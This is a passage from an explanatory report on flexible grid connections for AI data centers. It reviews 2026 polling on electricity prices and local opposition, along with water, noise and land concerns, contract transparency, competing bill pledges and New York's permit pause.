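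The generators would emit all of this exhaust in about two days' worth of running time, so a yearly average would understate what the neighbors breathe. The exhaust also mostly affects people near the site, while any savings on bills are spread across the utility's whole territory. Regulators could avoid most of the problem by requiring batteries, paused computing or the cleaner generators for planned cuts.

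### What the polls found

On the day AEMA launched, the AP-NORC Center and the University of Chicago published a poll of 3,424 adults taken in July 2026. Harder reports that 84 percent were concerned about data centers' effect on local electricity prices. Most Democrats (79 percent) and Republicans (76 percent) supported requiring developers to pay for the grid upgrades they need. The pollsters' summary, *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (Labow, 2026), adds that most people were also at least somewhat concerned about water supply and power outages. The share who were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental effects rose from 41 to 53 percent in a year.

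These results support AEMA's choice of subject but not necessarily its solution. The poll's question about upgrades was who should pay for them, and a developer could satisfy respondents on that point by paying for a new line, without ever cutting its power use. About six in ten people, including most Democrats and most Republicans, wanted to limit the number of new data centers (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026, *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI*), whereas AEMA's offer is meant to connect more of them.

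Other polls disagree about how much electricity matters. In a poll by Issues & Insights (2026), 37 percent of people said higher electricity costs would concern them most about a large nearby data center, more than chose any other effect, and another 21 percent chose greater demand on the grid. But *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), from Harvard's Salata Institute, reports that many people care more about how a data center would affect life in the community. People may tell a pollster that bills are their main worry but still support or oppose a data center for other reasons.

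Public opposition to data centers is already high. In May, Gallup found that seven in ten American adults opposed an AI data center in their area, and 48 percent of adults were strongly opposed (Jones (2026), *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports 61 percent opposed in a survey from June and July, up 12 points in four months. Opinions of AI in general barely changed over that period, so data centers themselves seem to have become less popular. In October, about two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centers anywhere in the country, and more opposed them in their own community (ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026)).

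Even a real saving may be hard to notice. Average US electricity rates rose 5.6 percent a year between 2020 and 2025, according to Hledik and colleagues. A one-time reduction of 3.4 percent would offset about seven months of such increases. Residents would see their bills rise slightly less than they otherwise would, and they would have to trust a utility or a data center company to tell them why. Sivaram conceded to Harder that flexible data centers are "a wonky topic".

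### Complaints that flexibility cannot answer

A campus that pauses some of its computing for 50 hours a year needs nearly as much water for cooling as one that never pauses. Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell University, told Ramakrishnan and Sanders that data centers' water use is "nationally modest but potentially locally decisive", since one large campus can strain a small town's supply. A different cooling system or a different site would address that problem.

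**Noise and land.** Data centers' cooling fans run all year, and generators add to the noise when a site cuts its use of grid power. Batteries take up more land. AEMA wants larger connections as well as faster ones, so a town might get a 500 MW campus where the grid would otherwise have allowed 300 MW. Ramakrishnan and Sanders cite a Pew analysis that found 87 percent of existing data centers are in urban areas, but most new ones are planned for rural areas. Many of the new neighbors will therefore have little experience with large industrial buildings.

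In ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026), 77 percent of registered voters were concerned that data center agreements are negotiated without public input, and half were very concerned. Flexible connections could add to this concern because they put more technical terms into contracts that are often confidential. For example, the size of the cut in power use that Google promised in Minnesota is redacted. AEMA could help by asking its members to publish how many megawatts they promise to cut, how often the utility calls for cuts, how much they deliver and how they do it. Giving consumer advocates or host towns a seat in the alliance would also help, but neither change would reduce noise from data centers.

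### Promises on bills and local permits

Communities are also hearing a different promise about their bills, the Ratepayer Protection Pledge that President Trump announced. The Rainey Center described it to voters as requiring major technology companies to build their own power plants for their data centers, so that local residents' prices are not affected. This promise is easier to explain than curtailment, and if the plants are built in time, it addresses energy prices, which flexibility mostly doesn't change.

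But a company can build its own plant and still use the shared grid, so residents would also need rules on who pays for the wires. If the plant burns gas, it adds exhaust and carbon. Ramakrishnan and Sanders report that about two-thirds of adults, including 56 percent of Republicans, want data centers to use clean energy. AEMA's approach needs fewer new plants, but residents have to rely on cuts in power use that they cannot see. The two approaches can be combined, as in the study by Brancucci and colleagues.

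Some governments are slowing data center construction. On 14 July 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, paused state environmental permits for data centers for up to a year while the state studies their effects, NationofChange reports. The order exempts applications the state had already deemed complete. New York's grid operator has since proposed a non-firm service for large loads, but a developer without the permit could not use it, even for a flexible data center.
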